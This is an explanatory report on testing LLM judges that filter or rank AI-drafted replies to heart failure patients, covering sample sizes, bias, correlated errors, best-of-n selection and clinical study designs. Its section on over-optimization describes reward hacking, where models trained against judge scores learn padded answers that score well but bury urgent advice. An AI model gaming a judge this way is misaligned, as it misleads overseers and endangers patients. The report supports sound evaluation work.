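Here m is the miss rate to rule out and n is the number of unsafe drafts. The left side is the chance that a judge with that miss rate catches all n drafts. For a miss rate of 1%, the smallest sufficient n is 299, because 0.99²⁹⁸ is just above 0.05 and 0.99²⁹⁹ is just below it. If a judge catches all 299 unsafe drafts, the test shows with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1%.

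If 2% of drafts are unsafe, the manufacturer has to collect about 299 ÷ 0.02 = 14,950 drafts to find 299 unsafe ones. The clinic would produce them in 15 days, but three clinicians spending a minute each on every draft would need a combined total of almost 750 hours to label them.

| Miss rate to rule out | Unsafe drafts, with none missed | Drafts sampled at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 1,450 |
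| 5% | 59 | 2,950 |
| 1% | 299 | 14,950 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 149,750 |

The heart failure judge misses one unsafe draft in ten, so it would almost certainly fail the 1% test. A limit this strict makes the most sense for the deadliest errors, which are also the hardest to collect. In the table of harms, drafts that could lead to a death make up 10 of every 10,000. Finding 299 of them would take 299,000 drafts, or about ten months of the clinic's messages.

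A test that allows no misses also fails many good judges. A judge that misses 0.5% of unsafe drafts, half the 1% limit, has only a 22% chance of catching all 299. Allowing one miss raises the number of unsafe drafts needed to 473, and allowing two raises it to 628. The manufacturer has to choose among these tests in advance. Otherwise it could see one miss in 299 drafts, extend the test to 473, and give a poor judge a second chance to pass.

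The formula also assumes that the cases are independent, and ten rewordings of one patient's message are closer to one case than to ten. If all 299 drafts come from English speakers, making the same claim about Spanish speakers would require another 299 drafts from Spanish speakers.

Published tests are often far smaller. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) reports a medical safety judge with 100% sensitivity on 120 items, but a majority of its human raters considered only eight of those items (6.7%) unsafe. A perfect score on eight items can't rule out a miss rate as high as 31%, and the paper calls the estimate imprecise. The judge also flagged 44% of the items, and only 15% of its flags were correct.

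### Adding unsafe drafts without making the test easy

The cheaper option is to enrich the sample with drafts that are known or likely to be unsafe. A manufacturer could use drafts that nurses corrected during a pilot, drafts that led to patient complaints, or the output of a weaker generator. It could also plant errors in good drafts.

Researchers can enrich a sample with harder questions without consulting the judge. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, a large medical benchmark, took 80% of its 3,800 questions from those on which none of five AI models had reproduced the reference answer word for word. These questions did prove harder, as Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 59% of them correctly, compared with 93% of the rest.

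Planted errors tend to be easier to catch than real ones. Someone planting an error might multiply a dose by ten, while a real generator might write a warm, accurate reply that misses that the patient's tight shoes could be a sign of her heart failure. Suppose the heart failure judge catches 98% of obvious errors and 58% of subtle ones. If one in five unsafe drafts in the clinic is subtle, its sensitivity there is 90%. If only one in twenty is subtle in the test set, the same judge scores 96%.

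In published tests, judges are much less reliable on harder items. Li and colleagues describe a study in which Claude Opus 4.6 checked medical concepts. Its kappa against human annotators was 0.78 on the original concepts and 0.24 on altered ones. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that two Qwen models judging pairs of answers were two to three times as inconsistent on a hard set as on an easy one, whatever the randomness setting.

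*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) has a better design for planted errors. It pairs each faulty record of an AI agent's work with a correct counterpart and measures how well the judge tells them apart. This exposes a judge that flags a topic rather than errors. For example, a judge that blocks every draft mentioning diuretics will catch every planted diuretic error, but it will also block every correct counterpart. The study also separately counts missed errors at the highest level of potential harm, and checks whether judges detect errors that leave the final answer unchanged. However, it tests LLM judges only on planted errors. Its comparison on naturally occurring errors covers only a benchmark's grader and a rule-based checker.

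A manufacturer that enriches its test set with unsafe drafts still needs a random sample of ordinary drafts. The manufacturer uses that sample to measure the false alarm rate and to weight the test results by how common each type of error is in the clinic. In a test set where half the drafts are unsafe, 95% of the heart failure judge's blocks would be correct, but only 27% are correct in the clinic, where unsafe drafts are much rarer.

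### Order and length

Where a text appears in a language model's input can affect the model's verdict. The usual test is to show the judge each pair of answers in both orders. A judge with no preference for position then picks the first answer half the time, and Norman and colleagues measured how far each of 21 judges departed from that. The gap ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, and eight judges exceeded 5 points. Newer models weren't always better. GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, had a gap of 8.3 points, compared with 4.5 for GPT-4o, from 2024.

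A ranking judge that receives four drafts needs a longer test, in which each draft appears in each of the four positions. Order can also affect a filter that receives several drafts or a long list of criteria at once.

Judges may also favor longer answers because length resembles thoroughness. Norman and colleagues found almost no sign of this. The correlation between verdicts and the difference in length was below 0.011 for every judge, though the study used only one rubric. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that most of the models it tested preferred longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred shorter ones. In *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), which tested judges that handle images as well as text, length affected verdicts even more than order did.

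*Judging the Judges* used two kinds of pairs to separate a preference for length from one for completeness. In one, the longer answer added only filler. In the other, the shorter answer was a truncated copy, so the longer one was better, and all five models chose it 88% to 100% of the time. A tester could do the same with the heart failure drafts. The judge should still block an unsafe reply after the tester adds three kind sentences, and it should block a safe reply if the tester deletes the sentence telling the patient to call the clinic today.

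### Favoring relatives and sharing their errors

A judge may prefer text from its own model family because the style and reasoning are familiar. The German study measured this by having several judges rate the same answers, so differences in answer quality could not affect the result. Four of five models rated their own answers 7.9 to 16.3 percentage points more favorably than judges from other families did. The fifth, Qwen3-4B, rated its own answers 4.4 points less favorably. In five of six comparisons, models also favored answers from another model in their family, by 4.0 to 11.5 points.

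These figures compare judges with other judges, not with physicians, so they don't show which judgments were correct. A regulator should ask for the same comparison against clinicians' labels. The MedJUDGE review suggests a simpler test, which is to attribute the same text to different models. That would catch a judge whose verdict depends on the model named, but not one that shares the generator's gaps in medical knowledge.

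Shared gaps are the more dangerous problem, because a judge can't penalize an error it would have made itself. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used models to grade other models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Each judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from its own provider, by marking wrong answers correct when it would have given the same ones. The paper recommends measuring error rates separately for each combination of judge and model. For the heart failure judge, that means testing it on unsafe drafts from the generator it will check.

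The MedJUDGE review recommends choosing a judge from a different model family than the generator and, where the stakes are higher, using a panel of judges from several families. A panel reduces errors less when its judges tend to make the same mistakes. The review calculates that if three judges are each wrong 15% of the time, a majority vote is wrong about 6% of the time when their errors are independent, but 11.4% of the time when their errors have a correlation of 0.6.

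Recent evidence suggests that changing model families helps less than hoped in the review. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items; if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges carried about as much information as 3.5 independent ones, and that errors were no more correlated within model families than across them. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), LLMs repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of automated judge.

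The medical data support the same conclusion. The German benchmark study searched for the combination of models that best matched the physicians. The winning panel of five had a kappa of 0.695, and its best member alone had 0.694.

A panel of judges may still be worth having, but the manufacturer can't count the judges' votes as independent evidence or find shared errors by looking for disagreement. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that a shared, internally consistent error leaves no contradiction to detect. The manufacturer can find such an error only by using labels from outside the models.

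### Verdicts that change and verdicts that should wait

The same judge can give different verdicts on the same draft. Language models usually generate text partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random it is. Setting the temperature to zero reduces the variation but doesn't eliminate it, perhaps because of small differences in how the vendor's computers process each request.

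In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared 50 pairs of answers ten times each, with the model version fixed and the temperature set to zero. It gave the same verdict all ten times on 80% of the pairs, and the average flip rate over all 50 was 6.4%. The overall winner was the same in all ten rounds, so anyone who checked only that result would have missed the instability. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that a temperature of zero cut GPT-4o-mini's flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8%, but GPT-4.1-mini's only from 13.9% to 7.9%.

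For a live filter, each individual verdict matters more than the total. If the judge blocks a certain unsafe draft seven times out of ten, a test that runs it once will probably record a success, but in use the filter will let such a draft through to three in ten patients. Running every test case ten times shows which drafts the judge blocks only some of the time. If the product will run the judge once per draft, the manufacturer should report the sensitivity of a single run, averaged over the ten.

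Consistency doesn't show that a judge is right. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave repeatable verdicts, with reliability above 0.95, but had the two largest order effects of the 21 judges.

A judge should sometimes abstain because it can't tell. In the German study, both physicians and models could abstain. The median physician's abstention rate rose from 2.7% on the easiest questions to 13.7% on the hardest. Seven of the nine models abstained on at most 0.51% of answers overall, and Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini never did. Only one model abstained noticeably more as the questions got harder. Physicians were supposed to abstain when they lacked the expertise to judge, so a well-informed model might reasonably abstain less often, but the models were still wrong on some answers.

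To test this in the heart failure judge, the manufacturer can remove information that a verdict depends on. For example, if a draft tells the patient to keep taking her usual tablets but the medication list has been removed, the judge should send the case to the nurse rather than pass the draft, because it has no basis for a verdict without the list.

### How closely judges match physicians

The German benchmark, from July 2026, is among the most careful comparisons with physicians. Its questions came from flashcards for medical students, and nine AI judges and a panel of ten physicians marked the same answers. On the 200 questions that all ten physicians rated, the best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, had a kappa of 0.694 with the physicians' consensus, and the weakest had 0.327. Individual physicians averaged 0.709 with the consensus of the other nine.

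The best judge did well, but the task was fairly easy. The physicians had a reference answer, and exam questions don't involve a patient's medication list or worries. The study states that its results do not establish clinical safety.

Lopez and colleagues reported even higher figures in March 2026. They used GPT-5.1 as the judge in seven tasks, and one clinician checked 200 to 500 items for each. F1 scores ran from 0.97 to 1.00. The tasks were narrow, though, such as finding the final diagnosis in a block of text or deciding whether an AI model had repeated a clinician's suggestion. None required the judge to assess whether advice was safe. Because only one clinician checked the items, it is also unknown how often another would have disagreed.

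F1 scores don't transfer between settings where the share of unsafe drafts differs. The heart failure judge has an F1 of 0.41 when 2% of drafts are unsafe, but it would have an F1 of 0.92 if half were unsafe.

AI judges can match physicians on one question but not on another. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), two physicians and a panel of three AI judges rated 95 simulated emergency consultations in which patients pressed an AI model for care they didn't need. The panel's kappa with each physician was about 0.95 on whether the model gave in. But the panel judged that the model refused appropriately in 55.8% of conversations, compared with 49.5% and 44.2% for the physicians.

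AI judges can agree with clinicians less often about safety than about other qualities. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), AI judges and clinicians scored health assistants on six qualities. Their scores fell within one level of each other 93% of the time for conversational quality but 79% of the time for clinical safety, the lowest of the six. A regulator also can't assume that a judge errs on the side of caution. The judges in *PatientAgentBench* tended to be stricter than the clinicians, but in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), all four AI judges were more lenient than the stricter of two clinicians on 50 items.

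*AI Consilium* (2026) cites a comparison of five judges with clinicians in which the best judge reproduced the human ratings on only some of eleven criteria. It concludes that developers should validate a judge against physicians on each criterion separately. The heart failure judge would need separate results for missed warning signs and unauthorized dose changes.

### The MedJUDGE review and its risk tiers

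Many medical studies offer less evidence for their judges than these do. The MedJUDGE review, by researchers mainly at the University of Pittsburgh, found that 13 of 49 healthcare studies used no human experts to validate their judges, and the rest used a median of three. The researchers screened 11,727 records from six databases, covering January 2020 to January 2026, and kept 33 studies. They found the other 16 through citations and similar sources.

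Of the 36 studies that involved people, 21 used four or fewer and five used at least 20. The people described as experts ranged from specialists with decades of experience to graduate students, and six studies gave no credentials.

Tests for bias were even rarer. Three studies tested for order effects, two for judges favoring their own output, and one for length bias. None checked whether judges could tell a minor error from a life-threatening one.

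The review's authors propose a framework, also called MedJUDGE, that asks for more evidence as the clinical risk rises:

| Tier | Use of the judge | Judge models | Expert validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, low risk | Research and education | Different family from the generator preferred | Panel at one site |
| B, moderate | Clinical support that a person must verify | Test with a different family | Specialists at several sites |
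| C, high | Directly informs patient care | Panel from several families | Several institutions, with replication |

The heart failure judge belongs in Tier C if the drafts it passes go straight to patients, and arguably in Tier B if a nurse reads every draft first. All 49 studies fell into the low and moderate categories, so none can serve as a model for Tier C. In Tiers B and C, a manufacturer must test a judge for demographic bias, for confusing minor errors with serious ones, and for favoring its own model family before deploying it. Tier C also requires an outside audit of those tests.

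In every tier, scores must change by less than 5% when the order of the material or the scoring scale changes, and the correlation between score and length must stay below 0.2. The paper describes these limits as starting points that nobody has yet validated on clinical tasks.

Their limits on total error, which they also call preliminary, require a system of judges to be wrong less than 30% of the time in Tier A, 10% in Tier B and 5% in Tier C. The heart failure judge is wrong on 510 of 10,000 drafts, or 5.1%, so it fails Tier C. A judge that passes every draft is wrong on only 200, or 2%, so it meets the limit. A filter would need one limit on missed unsafe drafts, counted separately at each level of harm, and another on false alarms.

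## Testing what selection does to the advice people receive

Bench tests measure how often a judge is wrong about individual drafts, but patients receive only the drafts that the judge approves or ranks first. Those drafts can be much safer or more dangerous than one would expect from the judge's error rate.

### What a filter lets through

The unsafe share of the advice that a filter passes depends on its two error rates and on how often the generator makes unsafe drafts:

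unsafe share of passed drafts = p × (1 − Se) ÷ [p × (1 − Se) + (1 − p) × Sp]

The unsafe share of the drafts a judge passes is p(1 − Se) ÷ [p(1 − Se) + (1 − p)Sp], where, as before, p is the unsafe share of all drafts, and Se and Sp are the judge's sensitivity and specificity. For the heart failure judge, this is 0.002 ÷ (0.002 + 0.931), or 0.21%, down from 2% before filtering. But the judge also blocks 6.7% of all drafts, and 73% of those it blocks are acceptable.

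The assumed 2% is low for recent chatbots. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), physicians assessed 888 answers from four public chatbots and found that between 5% (Claude) and 13% (GPT-4o and Llama 3) were unsafe. These models are now old, but a judge may well have to filter answers from a model that is no better. If 13% of drafts were unsafe, the heart failure judge would block 16% of all drafts, and about 1.5% of those it passed would still be unsafe.

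A filter also changes which errors reach patients. Suppose again that the judge catches 98% of obvious errors and 58% of subtle ones, and that one unsafe draft in five has a subtle error. Of the 20 unsafe replies it passes, about 17 have subtle errors. A nurse who spot-checks the passed replies is looking for errors that are harder to see than the ones the generator usually makes.

The judge can also harm patients by blocking their replies. If an unsafe reply counts as 1 unit of harm and getting no reply counts as h on average, the total harm per 10,000 messages is 200 without the judge and 20 + 670h with it, assuming nobody handles the blocked drafts. Although the judge removes nine-tenths of the unsafe advice, patients are better off without it if h is above 180 ÷ 670, which means that getting no reply is on average more than about 0.27 times as harmful as getting an unsafe one.

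A nurse who answers within the hour makes h much smaller. The test therefore has to follow every blocked message until the patient gets a reply, and record how long that took and whether the reply was right. According to Innolitics, the safety benchmarks in the FDA's August 2026 discussion paper would similarly measure how long a device takes to escalate a worsening case, and would count refusing too often as a failure.

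### Redrafting until a draft passes

Sending 670 messages to a nurse is expensive, so a manufacturer may have the generator rewrite each blocked reply until a draft passes. If every new draft had the same 2% chance of being unsafe, all 10,000 patients would get an automatic reply, and only about 21 would get an unsafe one, instead of 20.

But a generator that gets a message wrong once will probably get it wrong again. In the worst case, all 200 unsafe drafts come from 200 messages that the generator always gets wrong. The judge passes one in ten of those drafts, so redrafting continues until it passes an unsafe draft for each message. All 200 patients eventually receive an unsafe reply, as they would without a judge.

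Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives an exact formula for the chance that this kind of selection delivers a correct answer. The equivalent for an unsafe reply is:

chance of an unsafe reply = (u ÷ s) × [1 − (1 − s)ⁿ]

In this formula, u is the chance that a draft is unsafe and passes, s is the chance that a draft passes at all, and n is the maximum number of drafts. For the 200 difficult messages, u and s are both 10%. With a limit of three drafts, 27% of these messages (54) get an unsafe reply, compared with 20 messages without redrafting.

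Real generators do fail repeatedly on the same problems. Iyengar examined data on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, which solved each of 128 math problems 27% of the time on average. If the problems had been equally hard, ten attempts at each would have produced at least one correct answer for 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

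Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same problem in programming, where software tests served as the judge. More attempts could not lower the chance that a wrong program would pass. Problems that needed many attempts also tended to be harder, and wrong programs passed more often on harder problems. When they included a penalty for wrong programs, the best number of attempts was often below ten. For a weak model, it could be zero if a wrong program did more harm than a right one did good.

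The clinic would probably do best to allow one redraft and then call the nurse. The tests should use the same redraft limit the manufacturer chooses, because testing a judge only on first drafts doesn't show how it handles third drafts.

### Choosing the best of several drafts

A ranker usually uses best-of-n selection. The generator writes n drafts, the judge scores them, and the patient gets the highest-scoring one.

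The judge can rank a draft first because it is good or because an error inflates its score. Suppose that 1% of drafts contain an error that makes the judge score them above every good draft. The patient receives such a draft whenever the n drafts include at least one. If the drafts are independent, the probability of this is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 15% for 16 drafts, compared with 1% for a single draft.

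The table shows how the number of drafts matters for two invented judges. In both columns, 2% of drafts are unsafe. Each judge scores some of the unsafe drafts above every good draft and the rest below every good draft.

| Drafts per message | Unsafe replies if the judge overrates half of unsafe drafts | Unsafe replies if it overrates a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 0.4% |
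| 4 | 3.9% | 0.8% |
| 16 | 14.9% | 3.2% |
| 64 | 47.4% | 12.0% |

Picking a draft at random would give 2% in every row. The judge that overrates half of the unsafe drafts never does better than that. The judge that overrates a tenth of them is very useful with two drafts and still useful with four, but with more than ten it does worse than picking at random.

The heart failure judge has a sensitivity of 90%, so it passes a tenth of unsafe drafts. Sensitivity doesn't measure whether those drafts get top scores or only just pass. If they were spread evenly among the drafts that pass, choosing the highest-scoring of 16 drafts would give an unsafe reply about 0.21% of the time. If they all scored above the safe drafts, the rate would be 3.2%. The rates differ because, as Iyengar's mathematics shows, increasing the number of drafts makes the safety of the chosen draft depend less on the average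 passing draft and more on the few with the highest scores.

The table exaggerates the problem because it assumes that drafts are independent. If the generator made an error that the judge overrates in every draft for 1% of messages, and in no drafts for the rest, only 1% of patients would receive one, however many drafts there were. A regulator needs the real figure, which for 16 drafts lies between 1% and 15%. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proposes checking the top of a judge's score range before anyone uses the judge for best-of-n selection. The check needs correct answers from an independent source.

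### Good overall scores and poor choices

Even a judge with no overrated errors may be bad at choosing between answers. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four chatbot answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Across all the answers, its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores, which many developers would accept. But picking its top-scored answer captured only 21% of the improvement over random choice that a perfect judge would have achieved. GPT-5 chose the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

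Most of the correlation came from differences between prompts. For some prompts, all four answers were poor and GPT-5 gave them low scores, but that didn't help it choose among them. Within a prompt, the correlation was only 0.27. Similarly, a heart failure judge could give low scores to every reply about swollen ankles, because those messages are hard to answer, yet be unable to tell which of four replies is safe.

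GPT-5 also used only about 20 different scores, and it gave both answers the same score in 67% of the pairs Landesberg examined. When the top answers tie, the choice between them is random. When Landesberg had the model compare two answers directly instead of scoring each one, it captured 61.2% of the possible improvement on those pairs, up from 21.1%. Direct comparison did not always help as much with four answers to choose from.

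The same measures can be used in medicine, but the numbers don't apply there because the reference scores came from a general chatbot dataset, not from clinicians. A manufacturer of a medical ranker should report how much of the possible improvement the ranker achieves, how often it produces ties, and above all how often its first choice is unsafe, alongside the same rate for a random choice.

### Over-optimizing against a score

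Over-optimization, or reward hacking, occurs when a search for higher scores finds answers that score well but aren't better. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) credits Gao and colleagues with showing this in 2023 for learned reward models, which are trained to score answers. Other researchers tried combining several reward models, but according to *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), this reduced the problem without eliminating it.

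Newer models still have this problem. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a study of AI models that control robots, selection favored actions whose scores were too high, and did so more as the number of candidates grew. Choosing randomly among several high-scoring actions, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be picked, helped a little.

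The medical evidence comes from training, which optimizes for high scores much more strongly than choosing among 16 drafts does. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to answer medical questions, using a judge model's rubric scores as the reward. They ran the training once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models then checked which rubric criteria the answers actually met.

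With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, 39% of newly credited criteria were wrong at the start of training, meaning all three checkers rejected them, and 65% were wrong by the end. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Before training, GPT-4o-mini had agreed with the checkers on 82.9% of medical criteria and the stronger judge on 92.1%, so a nine-point gap in an ordinary accuracy test became much larger during training. On HealthBench, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini improved for a while and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the model trained with the stronger judge was still improving when training ended.

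The judges made ordinary mistakes, such as giving full credit for half of a two-part criterion, inferring a statement that the answer never made, or accepting content on roughly the right topic. A judge of heart failure advice that made these mistakes might credit a reply with telling the patient to call the clinic today when it only mentions that the clinic is open.

A stronger judge did not make up for gaps in the rubric. Models that graded without a rubric still preferred the answers from before training. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less factually correct and less concise.

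*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that training a small model on medical rubrics raised its rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on physician-written criteria not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model's answers were four times as long. In one emergency, the advice to call 911 first appeared after 2,165 characters.

The paper attributes the loss to the way the rubric added up points. Mentioning an extra item raised an answer's score by 7.3 points on average, while deleting its most important advice lowered the score by only 0.9. Shortening the answers by 42% didn't restore the physicians' score, but grouping the same criteria so that the model earned points only for meeting every criterion in a group recovered about a third of the loss. A manufacturer can run the deletion test on a ranking judge in an afternoon, before training or deploying anything.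 If removing "call the clinic today" barely changes the score, the judge will sometimes pick the draft without it.

Both studies used AI models for the final grading, although physicians wrote the criteria in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. Neither measured harm to patients. They show that a medical score can rise while other good measures of quality fall, but they don't show how often this would happen in a clinic that picks the best of four drafts.

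### When the judge becomes part of the treatment

In their November 2026 paper, Abou Mrad and colleagues build on these results to argue more broadly that a judge becomes part of the intervention once it determines what the system tells people. Agreement with clinicians shows how closely the judge matches their opinions on the test cases, but the claim to prove is now that people get better advice. The judge's own scores can't prove this, because selection favors whatever the judge rewards, including errors it misses. Someone independent of the judge therefore has to compare the changed system with the one it would replace.

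One classification distinguishes judges that only inform, judges that select outputs, and judges that supply training rewards. A judge that determines which cases a clinician reviews counts as selecting, even if the clinician makes every correction herself. That seems right, since she can't correct a case she never sees.

There is decent evidence that judges overlook errors that matter. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a study in which eight judge designs could barely tell an intact clinical note from one with a fact removed, although they were good at spotting added or altered facts. The reply about swollen ankles is dangerous because it leaves out advice. In a pediatric study they also cite, judges giving pass-or-fail verdicts passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians rated unsafe. When a judge replaced an expert panel in rating clinical texts, the preferred text changed in 41.7% of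 comparisons.

The argument is stronger for rankers and filters with redrafting than for filters that assess each draft once. A single-pass filter can't raise the unsafe share of the advice that goes out, as long as it blocks a larger share of unsafe drafts than of acceptable ones. It misses subtle errors, but still reduces the total number. Accurate error rates for the right generator are enough to determine how much unsafe advice gets through such a filter, so only the harm from withheld advice still has to be measured. A ranker or a filter with redrafting, however, can send out more unsafe advice than the generator would have sent alone.

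Selection by a judge can also work. The strong judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' study was still producing gains on HealthBench at the end. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) reports training a model, apparently without trouble, against one LLM judge only after the judge's rankings had passed a strict audit on separate cases. In the same experiments, a judge's errors in choosing between answers, but not its accuracy, predicted whether a model would learn to exploit it. Models exploited lenient judges but not strict ones, so the paper advises erring on the strict side. However, those experiments used small models and tasks with exact rules, and in a clinic a stricter judge leaves more patients waiting for a reply.

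Abou Mrad and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is weak. Nineteen of their 66 references are preprints, and they describe their specific requirements as proposals that need testing. One of them co-founded a company that builds infrastructure for autonomous clinical AI, so he may have an interest in how regulators oversee such systems. But the arithmetic of best-of-n selection is enough to show that a ranker's accuracy on single drafts can't establish that its choices are safe, so their central demand doesn't rest on any one of the disputed studies.

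They want the comparison to use sealed cases not used in development, assessors who don't know which system wrote which answer, and criteria set in advance. The same conditions apply when a judge helps choose a new version of the generator, which falls under the change control plan.

### Study designs, from replay to a randomized comparison

The FDA's discussion paper describes five ways to confirm benchmark results in clinical settings. Innolitics lists them in order of increasing rigor and patient exposure: retrospective evaluation, shadow deployment, standardized patients, clinician adjudication, and prospective studies. According to the paper, clinical confirmation "might not require a prospective clinical study in every case". Lenz considers the five methods reasonable and notes that they have been used for other kinds of devices, but the FDA is still asking which endpoints to use.

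Retrospective evaluation of a judge means replaying stored messages. The generator writes several drafts for each one, and clinicians label every draft, including those the judge would reject. The tester can then use the same labels to work out what patients would have received under any rule, such as sending the judge's first choice, sending a random draft, applying a stricter cut-off, or allowing up to three redrafts. If three clinicians each spend a minute per draft, labeling 16 drafts for each of 1,000 messages takes 800 clinician-hours. Labeling four drafts per message takes 200, so a manufacturer has good reason to decide early how many it needs. Replay can't show how patients would have replied.

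In a shadow deployment, the generator and judge process live messages while staff, who don't see the results, answer patients as usual. This reveals conditions that stored datasets often leave out, such as medication lists that arrive late or a rush of messages on Monday morning. It also shows how many cases would go to the nurse, but not how she would handle them, because she never receives them.

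Standardized patients are actors who follow a script. An actor might first write only that she is tired, mention her tight shoes in the third message, and report breathlessness at six on a Friday evening. The tester can see whether the judge passes a series of replies that each look fine but together delay the call to the clinic, and whether anyone follows up when the judge blocks a reply after hours. The tester can also ask the actor what she thinks she should do after reading the replies. This puts no real patient at risk, but actors write what their scripts call for, while real patients may leave out the important information.

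In clinician adjudication, clinicians read what real patients wrote, what the system sent or withheld, and what happened next. The FDA's paper allows reviewers to be blinded or unblinded, but those who assess a judge should be blinded, like the labeling panel. Adjudication ranks above shadow deployment and standardized patients on the FDA's list, but those studies also need someone to decide which replies were safe, so in practice most of them will include adjudication.

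In a randomized comparison with and without the judge, both groups should have the same generator and the same access to nurses, so that only the judge differs. If no clinic would send unfiltered drafts to patients, the control group should get whatever clinics provide now, such as replies that a nurse has read. The trial then compares the judge with current practice instead of with unfiltered drafts.

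The trial's feasibility depends on what it measures. If clinicians label every reply, detecting a fall in unsafe replies from 2% to 0.2% with the usual 80% power takes about 600 messages in each group. Suppose that 3% of patients who write in are hospitalized within a month and, as before, that one unsafe reply in 20 leads to an avoidable stay. The judge would then prevent 9 hospital stays per 10,000 patients, and detecting this reduction would take more than half a million patients in each group. The sensible main outcomes are therefore the safety of the advice patients receive and the time until they receive correct advice, with hospital stays recorded as a check.

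The FDA has not said publicly which of the five designs a given judge would need. For the heart failure judge, it would be reasonable to run a replay and a shadow deployment in every case, and to add a randomized comparison if no one reads its replies before they are sent.

### Why rejected drafts need labels too

In live use, a tester who labels only the advice that patients receive cannot tell whether the judge is any good, even though that is the advice that can hurt them. Every unsafe draft in that sample is one the judge missed, and the unsafe drafts it caught are never labelled. The tester finds 20 unsafe replies among 9,330, but would find the same rate with no judge and a generator that was wrong 0.21% of the time.

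Comparing judges by the unsafe share of the drafts they pass also rewards excessive blocking. A judge that caught 95% of unsafe drafts but blocked 40% of acceptable ones would pass 10 unsafe drafts and 5,880 acceptable ones. Its unsafe share would be 0.17%, which looks better than the heart failure judge's 0.21%. The labels would not show that it had withheld 3,920 acceptable drafts.

Testers who label only the drafts a ranker picks can mistake the judge's errors for the generator's. If 2% of the generator's drafts are unsafe, and the judge picks from four drafts and overrates half of the unsafe ones, 3.9% of the picked drafts are unsafe. A tester who sees only the picked drafts will conclude that the generator is wrong 3.9% of the time, when the judge has nearly doubled the rate.

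Testers can just as easily overestimate the judge's sensitivity, the share of unsafe drafts it blocks, because nurses read the blocked drafts as part of their job and so label them without extra work. Suppose they label all 670 blocked drafts and find 180 unsafe ones, and the tester checks a random tenth of the passed drafts and finds 2 more. Pooling these counts gives a sensitivity of 180 ÷ 182, or 99%. But each of the 2 represents about 10 unsafe passed drafts, so the correct estimate is 180 ÷ 200, or 90%.

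Even the right calculation is imprecise with so few misses. A count of 2 is consistent with an average of about 0.2 to 7.2, so the sensitivity could be anywhere from 71% to 99%. The tester needs to label more of the passed drafts, which is tedious because only about one in 470 will be bad. For a ranker, the equivalent is to label all the drafts for a random sample of messages.

### Trials of systems with a checking model

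No published trial appears to have randomized patients to AI advice with and without an AI judge. The closest large trial tested a model that checks clinicians' work. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) studied AI Consult, a tool that reads what a clinician enters in the patient's record and raises alerts, with red for the most serious. The trial took place in 16 clinics in Kenya and randomized 103 clinical officers, who provide much of the country's primary care, to work with or without the tool. The researchers randomized clinicians instead of patients because a clinician could not realistically switch between using the tool and working without it from one patient to the next.

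Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of the 4,693 patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% of the 4,654 in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the tool may have helped modestly or not at all. Reviewers found better diagnoses and treatment plans in the records of clinicians who had the tool. The trial was too small to rule out rare harms, and the researchers cite an estimate that detecting modest differences in events like deaths and hospital stays would take more than 100,000 patients.

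An expert panel reviewed 1,000 cases with red alerts and rated the tool's advice as mostly or definitely safe in 91.8% of them. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases and ignored it in 23.2%. The panel thought clinicians' decisions to follow or ignore the advice were justified in just 28.4% of cases. A checking model that only warns can therefore be right most of the time and still have little effect.

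*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* suggests why. In this study of the tool in the same network of clinics, clinicians lost confidence in it when it gave poor responses, and then ignored many good recommendations. The heart failure judge could easily have this effect on a nurse, because 49 of the 67 drafts it sends her each day are fine. After a few weeks she may start approving the drafts without much thought, and a trial should run long enough to detect this.

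Some systems check an AI's own output, but their trials provide little evidence about the checking. *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* describes MEDIC, which drafts directions for taking medicines. Its safety checks stop a suggestion when, for example, essential information is missing or a component such as the dose form has conflicting values. The study reports how often each kind of check was triggered. These checks compare the directions with a medication catalog, so they are closer to the heart failure assistant's fixed rules than to its judge.

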